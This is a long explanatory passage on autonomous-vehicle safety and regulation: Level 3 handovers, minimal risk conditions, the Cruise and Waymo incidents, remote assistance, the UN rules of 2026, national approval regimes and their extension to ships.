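Level 3 also gives people who have stopped paying attention far more help in taking over than Level 2 does. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, a 2025 study of two Level 2 cars, found that their takeover warnings came only about half a second before the car left its lane. These warnings are only a backup, because Level 2 drivers are supposed to be watching already.

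The field record contains no well-known crash caused by a failed Level 3 handover. This is weak evidence that handovers are safe, because there have been few Level 3 cars and they have operated in narrow domains. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about 3/n. Ten thousand handovers without a crash would be compatible with a rate of one crash in 3,300. A motorway feature used by a million people would reach 3,300 handovers very quickly.

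### Why carmakers withdrew

Audi was the first to try. In 2017 it presented an A8 saloon with a Level 3 feature for traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, but it never activated the feature for customers. It abandoned the plan in spring 2020, when the model was already halfway through its life and there were still no international rules for approving the feature. Governments adopted such rules, in Regulation 157, a few weeks later.

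Honda became the first company to supply a Level 3 car to customers, in Japan in March 2021. It leased out only 100 of its Legend saloons with a traffic-jam feature, and ended production of the model within about a year. Mercedes-Benz followed in Germany in 2022 with Drive Pilot, which had a narrow operating domain. In 2024, BMW offered a feature for its 7 Series that worked at up to 60 km/h, including in the dark.

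Both German companies dropped Level 3 from the updated versions of these cars in early 2026, mainly because of cost and weak demand. A car that has to keep driving after a fault needs expensive sensors and backup brakes, steering and power, and few customers would pay for a feature they could seldom use. Supply was also uncertain, because Luminar, which had agreed to develop a laser sensor for Mercedes-Benz, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. Stellantis, the owner of Peugeot and Jeep, had already shelved its own Level 3 system in 2025 over similar concerns about cost and demand.

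Neither Mercedes-Benz nor BMW withdrew because of handover crashes, so their decisions don't prove the critics right. But the difficulty of handovers probably contributed indirectly. It is one reason regulators and makers began with low speeds and demanded backup hardware, which made the product less useful and more expensive. Meanwhile, cheaper Level 2 features had spread to faster roads and city streets. Because these features leave the driver responsible throughout, makers also avoid some difficult questions about who is to blame after a takeover request.

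In December 2025 China's industry ministry approved the country's first two Level 3 cars. One, from Changan, drives itself in traffic jams at up to 50 km/h on certain roads in Chongqing, and the other, from BAIC's Arcfox brand, does so at up to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing. The approvals initially covered fleets run by designated companies, not private owners. The authorities can therefore gather evidence from trained users, but they will learn less about how ordinary buyers respond to a takeover request after months of uneventful commuting.

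General Motors announced in October 2025 that it would introduce "eyes-off" motorway driving in 2028, starting with the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ, and Ford announced a similar plan for the same year. "Eyes-off" could mean Level 3, in which case drivers will face handovers at speeds closer to those in the BMW simulator, or Level 4, in which case a user who sleeps through the alarm will only be delayed.

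## Stopping safely without a human

A Level 4 feature must be able to stop the vehicle safely throughout its operational design domain, because it cannot rely on a human to take over. SAE International lets manufacturers block passengers from taking over during the fallback if that lowers the risk of a crash, as it might when a passenger has just woken up.

### Driving, fallback and the safe stop

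J3016 treats driving, the fallback and reaching a minimal risk condition as three separate functions. At Level 4, the fallback ends when the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition, whereas a person who takes over from a Level 3 feature may keep driving.

Suppose a driverless taxi's main computer fails on a city street. The fallback is for a backup computer to take over, slow the taxi and steer it towards the kerb. Once the taxi has parked with its hazard lights on, it is in a minimal risk condition. A taxi without the backup computer might drive just as well on an ordinary day, but it could not pull over safely after this failure.

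The fallback works only if enough of the automation still functions to perform it, so SAE International's examples include a backup power source as well as a spare computer. If the backups fail too, some vehicles brake to a halt wherever they are as a last resort. Under J3016, this "failure mitigation strategy", which can also stop a Level 3 car whose user does not respond, is not part of the fallback. Bystanders can't easily tell whether a car standing in a traffic lane with its hazard lights flashing has completed its fallback or lost the ability to perform one.

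### Where to stop

If a faulty car can still drive reliably, returning to a depot is usually the best option because it gets the car off the road. Pulling over is the next best option, and stopping in the lane is the last resort. That order can change with the speed of the traffic, the layout of the road and the nature of the fault.

| Option | When it makes sense | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Limp to a depot | Minor fault, slow streets, short distance | The fault gets worse on the way |
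| Pull over | Steering and sensors work, and there is a shoulder or free kerb | Hitting someone while changing lanes or moving off |
| Stop in the lane | Slow traffic, or a fault in the steering or sensors | Other vehicles run into the car, or cannot get past |

A stopped car is more dangerous on a fast road because the drivers behind need more distance to stop. A driver who takes t seconds to react and then brakes at a rate a needs a distance of vt + v²/2a to stop from speed v. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², that is about 35 metres at 30 mph and 114 metres at 65 mph. If a bend hides the stopped car until the driver is 80 metres away, a driver at 30 mph stops well short of it, but a driver at 65 mph hits it at about 45 mph.

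Pulling over avoids much of that danger but adds a manoeuvre, which has risks of its own. Let m be the chance of a crash during the manoeuvre, q the chance of a crash for each minute spent in the lane, r the same chance at the roadside, and T the number of minutes until help arrives. For small risks, pulling over is safer if

m < (q − r) × T

Staying put on a motorway is dangerous, so even a fairly risky manoeuvre is worthwhile. On a quiet street where help is a minute away, the car may do better to stay where it is. The risk of the manoeuvre also depends on whether the car has correctly detected what is around it, and a car that has just crashed or lost a sensor may not have.

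Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite its name, a "minimal risk condition" need not carry the lowest available risk, only a lower one. The definition also covers only the risk of a crash, so it does not account for an ambulance stuck behind the car or passengers stranded on an expressway. A car stays upright when it stops, whereas some robots can fall over or drop a load.

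### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, an empty driverless car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian along the road while trying to pull over. The car belonged to Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned mostly by General Motors. Cruise (2024) published two investigations, one by the engineering consultancy Exponent into the technical causes and one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel into the company's dealings with regulators.

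The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. On the far side of the junction, a pedestrian was crossing against the signal. She walked across the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her into the path of the Cruise car.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
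| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

Exponent thought that the car might not have been able to avoid hitting her, while Koopman argued that braking as soon as she landed in the lane would have prevented the impact. They agree that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

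The car moved because its software got the location of the impact wrong. The software located impacts using the last tracked position of the object the car had hit. The pedestrian was so close to the front of the car that its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, and the software classified the impact as a side collision. It was programmed to make an emergency stop after a serious frontal collision but to continue to the outermost lane after a less severe side collision. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software kept searching for a place to stop.

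Better recognition of pedestrians would not have changed this decision. After a collision, the software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person, so the decision depended on her position. A backup computer would not have helped either, because Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault. The car eventually stopped because one of its wheels was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car. According to Koopman, it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

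Koopman argues that the car should have needed permission from Cruise's remote staff before moving again. They connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car had already moved off after pausing for only a twentieth of a second. On a street with a 25 mph limit, waiting a few more seconds in the lane would have added little risk. The same rule would be harder to justify on a motorway, where a car might have to wait in fast traffic after a minor bump. The rule could therefore depend on the road. Waymo, by contrast, told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) in February 2026 that its cars are designed to pull over after detecting a collision, "with or without" confirmation from a remote agent. This design is safe only if the car can reliably detect a person trapped underneath.

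Cruise then made matters worse for itself by not mentioning the dragging to regulators, although more than 100 employees knew about it before the company met officials the next day. Staff played or tried to play the full video at those meetings, but a poor internet connection probably disrupted it in three of them. The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead them. However, it had not interviewed the regulators, and Smith (2024) noted that its report covered Cruise's internal discussions at length but omitted GM's, although both companies were its clients.

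### What remote assistants may decide

A driverless car that stops is often waiting for advice. In one of J3016's examples of remote assistance, a car stops for an object that looks too big to drive over, and a remote human sees that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. In another, a car meets unannounced roadworks and the human provides a new path around them. The human may also revise the car's goals.

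Waymo described its system to Markey, a US senator investigating the practice. Its agents answer questions sent by the cars rather than watching them continuously. An available agent usually answers within seconds, then moves on to the next car. The tasks range from checking whether a passenger has left the cabin dirty to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car's software can reject a suggestion, and it resolves most of its questions before an agent answers.

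In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote human agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Half of the agents worked in the Philippines. A more experienced team in the United States dealt with crashes and the police. That team could also prompt a car stranded beside the shoulder of a fast road to move off the road at 2 mph, with the steering held at fixed angles. This comes close to remote driving, though the car would already have stopped by itself. Waymo said it had used the tool only in training.

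Messages took about 150 milliseconds one way between a car and an American centre, and 250 milliseconds for a centre abroad. A car at 30 mph covers just over 3 metres in 250 milliseconds. That delay would matter a great deal to someone steering by video, but much less to someone answering a question, because the car keeps monitoring the road and can discard an outdated answer. If the connection fails, Waymo's cars are designed to keep driving until they find somewhere to pull over.

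Tesla's staff, by contrast, can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published and which covers seven companies. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. No federal standard limits these delays. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help, so outsiders can't work out how heavily a fleet depends on its remote staff.

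The companies also assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Yet the Waymo car in Austin drove past a school bus after an agent wrongly told it that the bus's signals were off. Software can use its own sensors to reject a suggested path that would hit a cyclist, but it is much less able to check an agent's answer when it requested that answer because its own reading was uncertain.

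### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA)'s account of a public hearing the following March. Waymo eventually suspended the service.

The cars were programmed to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 that day. Sometimes, however, a car asked a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go. So many cars asked at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Police were directing traffic by hand at some junctions, which is also difficult for driverless cars to handle. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its cars partly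 because of how they handled such junctions (Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

People had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and the city's emergency crews moved at least two themselves. One or more cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services went unanswered for long periods, and the city once waited almost an hour for a response.

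Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The evidence mostly supports him, since each car did roughly what Waymo had designed it to do. But the design also contributed, because the cars sent confirmation requests in a situation they could usually handle.

The event also doesn't fit clearly into J3016's categories. A car waiting for an answer has not necessarily suffered a failure or left its domain, so it may have no trigger for the fallback. Waymo regards the automation as still driving while the car waits. A car can therefore block a junction for half an hour without trying to reach a minimal risk condition.

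### When a whole fleet stops

A remote-assistance team can be small because different cars usually need help at different times. Suppose 70 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a question, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If a fleet sends an average of 100 unrelated questions a minute, the number in any given minute will typically differ from that average by about √100 = 10, so the team will almost never fall behind.

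The assumption that the cars' questions are unrelated fails in a power cut. If 1,500 cars request help at the same moment, the last one waits nearly 11 minutes, and by then the first may need help at another dark signal. Doubling the staff would only halve the wait. Answering every car within 30 seconds would take 1,500 staff, one per car, which would defeat much of the purpose of a driverless fleet.

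Cars that stop together can also block each other. In a post for Stanford CIS, Smith noted that some of the stalled Waymos were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is hard if the software and the agents handle each car separately. Pulling over has a similar weakness, because a kerb with space for one car may not have space for twenty. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the prospect of hundreds of stalled cars after an earthquake or a fire.

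A fault in the automation can have the same effect. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on roads in Wuhan. Some stood in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic (GDN Online). Police reported no injuries, though Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* mentions videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

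*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (Caixin Global, 2026) reported that a suspected system failure had triggered safety stops. If so, the cars stopped as intended, but stopping in the lane was a poor choice for an expressway. A stop that is reasonable for one faulty car is far more disruptive when a hundred cars stop at once. China afterwards suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles (S&P Global, *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*).

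Operators can reduce this danger by withdrawing cars before they get stuck. When a storm approached San Francisco on 18 November 2026, Waymo cut the number of cars on the road and paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Several cars still got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*), but far fewer than in the power cut. Operators have time to withdraw cars when a storm is forecast, but not when a substation catches fire.

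After the power cut, Waymo adjusted its software, gave its hotline staff more training and introduced a system to prioritise the most urgent problems. It would not tell the city when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. Its driverless cars also spend less time on fast roads now, because California barred them from freeways on 11 November 2026 after they drove into roadworks, and Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere (Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo still provides more than half a million trips a week on other streets, where a stopped car is less likely to cause a high-speed crash but can still block an ambulance.

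### Reporting stops in unsafe places

Regulators can't judge how well these stops work unless companies report them. At the San Francisco hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. A spring 2026 draft of the UN's June 2026 rules for automated driving required makers to report cases in which a system needed to reach a "mitigated risk condition" and failed. The draft used that term in place of the less modest "minimal risk condition".

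GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposal that SAE submitted on 26 April to revise this item. SAE kept the draft's four descriptions of a reportable failure. In its rationale, SAE noted that the text did not require a report when a car reached the condition in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way, and that the regulation did not define an unsafe place.

Under that reading, a taxi that made a controlled stop in the middle lane of a ring road could count as a success, and so could one that forced a cyclist to swerve as it pulled over, as long as it ended up parked. Makers might have to report a resulting crash under another item, but regulators wouldn't learn of the near misses that could have warned them of it.

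A broader reporting duty would be difficult because makers would have to decide what "unsafe" means. A lane where stopping is tolerable at three in the morning may be dangerous at rush hour, and a cautious company could look worse than a careless one because it reported more. Makers could avoid that judgement by reporting facts for every stop outside a parking place: the location, the speed limit, how long the car stood there, whether it blocked a lane and whether someone else had to move it. These reports would also cover waiting cars that had never begun a fallback.

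## How law turns a domain into a permission

J3016 imposes no requirements. A maker that labels a feature "Level 4, city centre, daylight" has only described it; the right to run it there comes from law. An authority typically takes the maker's description of the operational design domain, asks for evidence that the feature is safe within it, and then makes the description binding.

### The steps of an approval

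Suppose a company wants to run driverless minibuses between a railway station and a hospital, at up to 30 mph and never in snow. Procedures vary between countries, but most approvals follow roughly these steps:

1. The company declares the domain: the route, the speed, the weather and the traffic.
2. It submits a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the minibus is safe enough throughout that domain.
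3. An authority examines the argument, audits the company and may run tests of its own.
4. The authority approves the minibus for that domain only. The minibus may not drive itself in snow or beyond the hospital, however well it might cope.
5. The company reports incidents and applies again if it wants a larger domain. The authority can suspend or withdraw the approval.

The domain keeps the second step manageable, because the company doesn't have to prove that the minibus can drive in snow. But *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* points out that a maker can limit its safety case this way only if the vehicle has a way to stay inside the domain, such as a safe stop. The company must therefore show that the risk is acceptable in every situation within the domain and that the minibus responds safely when snow starts to fall halfway to the hospital.

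The third step differs most between countries. Europe uses type approval, in which an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the regulator can order a recall afterwards.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 WP.29, a United Nations forum on vehicle regulations, adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems. It voted twice because the rules fall under two treaties with different members. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose parties accept each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition but includes the United States, Canada and China. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported that more than half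 of the 62 parties to the first agreement took part and agreed unanimously, and that 13 countries voted for the second text.

Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and small four-wheelers. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group explained that the rules rely less on pass/fail tests than on the maker's safety management, its safety case and its monitoring of cars in service. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who wrote the British taxonomy of domains, called this a departure from traditional vehicle regulation.

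The draft global regulation requires the maker to describe the domain's geographic limits, roads, speed limits, weather, lighting, other road users and traffic, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*. A month before the vote, experts were still discussing who counts as a road user. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) records that the group Sentient Futures asked them to include animals. The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as pedestrian behaviours, but some experts asked whether including animals would require cars to respond to insects, and the experts postponed the decision.

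The rules for domain exits distinguish features that can call on a fallback user from features that never do. SAE proposed guidance that would require both kinds to aim to stop in a safe location that traffic rules allow (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026)). The regulations specify when a car must reach a "mitigated risk condition", but not how it gets there or where it ends up. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* includes stopping in the lane as a possible end state. In September the United Kingdom listed open questions, such as how a car without a fallback user should record what it does after leaving its domain.

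The duties towards users are also unfinished. Sidley mentions a requirement that the car tell users immediately whether an attempt to switch on a feature has succeeded. Handing back control is harder. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a catalogue of working papers on vehicle rules, summarises a set of amendments that Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed within about three months of the vote. They argued that the text doesn't clearly define when a handover begins, and that someone could read it as obliging the car to start one whenever the user asks. Under their proposals, the car would:

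- intensify its warnings if the user is slow to respond;
- stop showing films and other entertainment that it allows only during automated driving;
- give up control gradually, and take it back if the vehicle starts to respond unsafely;
- make a safe stop if there isn't enough time for a handover.

The third proposal addresses a weakness in UN Regulation 157, under which a fast but bad takeover can end the car's involvement.

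An authority can't inspect every line of a car's software, so the UN rules require it to inspect the company as well. The maker must run a safety management system from development through the years after sale, with periodic internal and external audits. The maker must also show in a safety case that the car poses no unreasonable risk, using evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and show that its simulations are credible.

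An automated driving system (ADS) is compared with a competent and careful human driver. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, makers explain how they apply this comparison, and no approach is presumed better. One maker could compare crash rates with those of a selected group of drivers, while another could compare how its car and a good driver behave in particular situations. Sidley quotes a stricter requirement, that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". No finite set of tests can confirm that, so the authority has to judge the maker's argument. The United Kingdom has also found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment instructions, and that some instructions match no requirement.

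Once the cars are on the road, the maker must monitor them, investigate incidents and report them to the authorities, and the cars must store safety-related data. The previously disputed guidance on failed safe stops changed in July. A stop now counts as failed if the car does not reach a safe state in the way the maker's safety case describes. But the drafters removed wording about the chosen stopping place and postponed the question of stops whose location contributes to a collision.

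### What has to happen before the rules apply

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement, giving them six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object. A party can also opt out individually. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* predicted in June that the rules would take effect in roughly a month, but the treaty procedure doesn't allow that.

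Global Technical Regulation 26 takes effect only when countries put it into national law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026), each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to start that process, and to explain in writing if it finds that it can't adopt the text. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States won't copy the text into its own regulations. American safety standards must be specific and objective, and a safety case doesn't meet either requirement. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance instead and will take comments until July 2027.

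China has moved faster, publishing a mandatory standard for Level 3 and 4 vehicles on 30 July 2026. The standard will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later (GlobalAutoRegs). A Chinese delegate told the UN working party that the national rules build on the global draft and add more detail.

The official guidance on interpreting both UN texts will not come up for adoption until March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Authorities could therefore spend about two months approving cars under Regulation 185 with only draft guidance. A second group has until January 2029 to propose amendments, and the description of domains is on its list. The FIA, which represents motoring organisations, called the rules a beginning rather than a "definitive validation of this technology"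 in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

### Four national and regional regimes

Approval under the UN rules will let a maker sell a car in many countries, but it won't oblige a city to accept a driverless taxi service, because permission to operate depends on national and local law.

| Regime | Who approves | What they approve | Role of the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
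| European Union | A member state's vehicle authority | A type of driverless vehicle | The maker declares it, and the tests follow from it |
| Germany | A federal authority, then a state authority | The vehicle, then its operating area | The state authority approves the actual roads |
| California | The DMV, and a second agency for paid rides | A company's fleet | The permit states it |
| United Kingdom | The transport secretary | A vehicle and each of its self-driving features | The authorisation states the places and circumstances |

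The EU's Regulation 2022/1426 originally let makers register no more than 1,500 driverless vehicles of each type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited numbers possible for one use, automated valet parking. It limits these cars to 30 km/h and requires them to stop safely if they detect that someone has misused or damaged them. A car that appears to have left its domain only because of a positioning error may continue once it has confirmed that it is still inside. The maker selects the relevant test scenarios from a list, but the authority can add others from within the domain and sets the pass criteria.

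German law requires separate approvals for a driverless vehicle and the area where it operates. Under a 2021 act, the Federal Motor Transport Authority decides whether the vehicle is technically fit, and an authority in the federal state decides where it may run. The state authority can consider local hazards that a national approval would not cover, such as a dangerous tram crossing. The law also requires a human "technical supervisor", who need not watch the vehicle constantly but must be able to deactivate it and authorise manoeuvres remotely.

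California writes the domain into the permit. On 30 September 2021 the DMV authorised Cruise and Waymo to offer services in San Francisco, but for different domains. Cruise's cars could drive with nobody on board at up to 30 mph, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., in no more than light rain and light fog. Waymo's could drive on roads with limits of up to 65 mph, in rain and light fog, with a safety driver. A company has to certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside the stated domain, and it needs the DMV's approval to change that domain. The DMV can also suspend a permit immediately, as it did after the Cruise crash.

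### Legal responsibility in the United Kingdom

Like J3016, the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines a self-driving vehicle partly by what its maker intends, but it also requires the vehicle to be able to drive safely and legally, without anyone monitoring it, in the intended places and circumstances. A company must then take responsibility for the vehicle as its "authorised self-driving entity". The company must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations.

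The act calls the person in the driver's seat of such a car the user-in-charge. When the car issues a transition demand, a transition period of a set length begins, and responsibility for driving then moves in stages.

| Moment | User-in-charge | Authorised company |
|---|---|---|
| The car is driving itself | Immune from prosecution for how it drives | Answers to the regulator for the driving |
| The transition period is running | Still immune, but should prepare to drive | Still answers for the driving |
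| The user takes control | Liable as the driver | Answers for what the car did earlier |
| The period ends and nobody has taken over | Liable as the driver | Must have designed the car to deal with this safely |

If a self-driving car jumps a red light before demanding that the user take over, the police can't prosecute the user, and they don't prosecute the company as if it were a driver. The regulator can fine the company, order it to correct the fault, or change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. These sanctions suit software better than a fine for each offence would, because the same fault may affect thousands of cars. The user remains responsible for matters other than driving, such as insurance and children's seat belts, and must be fit to drive throughout.

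In the last row of the table, the user and the company have duties at the same time. A user who sleeps through the demand becomes legally responsible for a moving car that only its software is controlling, while the company has to ensure that the car reacts safely. That gives users a strong reason to stay awake, but if the car then stops badly, each side can blame the other. Successful takeovers will cause disputes too, because the law treats the user as the driver from the moment they take control, well before the steering settled in the Leeds simulator experiment.

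An injured person doesn't have to wait for these disputes to end. Under a 2018 act, the insurer pays for an accident that the car causes while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Driverless taxis have no user-in-charge, so a licensed operator takes on duties such as dealing with breakdowns. The government plans to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027, and has set up a separate permit for earlier trials of passenger services.

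### How Waymo's domain grew

Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020. Arizona required a written statement that the cars could obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition after a failure, but it didn't examine a safety case. Waymo published its own evidence that month, though no official had to decide whether it was good enough. Waymo's cars had driven 6.1 million miles with safety drivers in 2019, and 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel by September 2020. The company counted 47 collisions and minor contacts, including those that simulations predicted would have happened if a safety driver had not intervened.

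In San Francisco, Waymo needed permission from the state DMV to drive its cars and from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. In August 2023 the commission voted 3–1 to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. The city's fire department had complained that the cars obstructed its crews, but the city had the power only to object, not to refuse permission. John Reynolds, a commissioner who voted in favour, acknowledged that the commission didn't yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers.

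In March 2024, the commission added Los Angeles and the peninsula south of San Francisco, including freeways, again over local objections. Waymo at first carried only employees on freeways and did not carry the public on them until November 2025. By then its cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver, mostly on ordinary streets. Waymo's researchers had studied the first 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of street.

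That is strong evidence for the streets the cars had been using, but weak evidence for freeways, where crashes are rarer and happen at higher speeds. In the United States, about one person dies for every 80 million miles driven. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would need about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower, and more on freeways, which have fewer deaths per mile. Waymo could not have gathered that much evidence before the approval, so the case for freeways had to rest on simulation, track tests and supervised driving. The gradual opening then supplied some of the missing data, at some risk to the first passengers and the people driving near them.

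The DMV reversed this expansion within a year, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because they had driven into roadworks. The problem was mostly the roadworks, a temporary condition that can appear on any approved freeway, rather than the road type the permit had added.

Airports have a different veto because they control access to their own terminals. San Francisco International gave Waymo a permit in September 2025 that allowed operation first with a specialist in the driver's seat, then with rides for employees, and finally with rides for customers. The airport could stop the rollout at any stage. Austin's school district had no such power when it asked Waymo to stay away at school times, because Texas law leaves the regulation of automated driving to the state.

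Weather limits can change within hours. Waymo introduced its flood restrictions of April 2026 on the day of the incident that prompted them. A company can shrink its domain without permission, while enlarging it in California can take months. This difference is useful provided the company notices the danger before the authority does.

### Makers that define the domain they are judged by

In all these regimes, the maker writes the first description of the domain. It also writes the safety case, often chooses how to compare its car with a human driver, and under the UN guidance helps define what counts as a failed stop. A maker could exclude from the domain the conditions its car handles worst and then truthfully report excellent results in the remaining ones.

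Excluding a condition from the domain doesn't excuse the car from reacting to it. A taxi whose domain excludes roadworks must still recognise them and stop or turn away, and the authority can judge how well it does so. Narrow domains also lose the maker customers, as Mercedes-Benz found. It makes sense for the maker to write the first draft of the domain, because its engineers know the car's limits better than any official does. A domain fixed by law would suit some technologies and exclude others for no good reason.

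This answer depends on whether the authority can challenge the draft. European authorities can demand extra scenarios, but those scenarios must fall within the maker's domain. Arizona in 2020 did not review Waymo's domain. Even a careful reviewer can miss what the list of attributes leaves out. WMG, Khastgir's research group at Warwick, pointed out during work on the UN guidance that a domain does not define traffic behaviour (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). Two cities could therefore match on every attribute even if drivers in only one of them routinely ignore pedestrian crossings.

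Authorities could also ask how often the car will meet each condition that its maker has excluded. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and meets an excluded type of roadworks once every 10,000 miles. Its cars will leave their domain 200 times a week for that reason alone. The cars will still meet roadworks that the maker has excluded, so an authority could refuse the exclusion or require proof that the cars handle every such exit safely.

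## Carrying the scheme over to ships, drones and other robots

Engineers outside the car industry also limit where their machines may act without supervision. These limits differ from those for cars mainly because the machines behave differently when they stop. A car can usually park, but a ship without propulsion drifts and a drone without power falls.

| Part of the scheme | Cargo ships | Drones in Europe | Surgical robots |
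|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Set separately for each function and phase of the voyage | A remote pilot is in command, though automation may do most of the flying | Six levels, 0 to 5 |
| Domain | One envelope for the ship and a domain for each system | A block of air and the ground beneath it | Outside the levels; makers seek clearance for particular procedures |
| Exit | The ship can't stay within its envelope | The drone leaves its normal flying space, then an outer boundary | Outside the levels |
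| Fallback | A fallback state, then a contingency plan | Return or land; in an emergency, end the flight | Outside the levels, though a surgeon is normally present |

### Ships: one envelope around many domains

In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, its first code for autonomous and remotely operated ships. The code covers cargo ships. It took effect on 1 July as a non-mandatory code, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032.

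*Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer* (Fjørtoft and Rødseth, 2020) traces a ship's "operational envelope" to the operational design domain that J3016 defines for cars. The IMO uses both terms. Each automated system on board has its own domain, and the ship as a whole has an envelope, which includes its sailing area, traffic, weather limits and radio coverage.

The envelope also records which tasks people do and which software does. J3016 keeps role and domain apart, but they are harder to separate on a ship because the division of work changes during a voyage. For example, software might steer in open water and a remote operator might steer in harbour.

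Suppose a small cargo ship watches for other vessels with cameras and radar. Fog takes the camera system outside its domain. If the ship can continue safely on radar, it is still within its envelope, in what IMO calls a degraded state. If the radar then fails, the ship leaves its envelope and must enter a fallback state its designers defined in advance, such as holding position with its thrusters. If it can't do that, a contingency plan applies. A J3016 feature has only one domain, so the standard has no equivalent to the degraded state.

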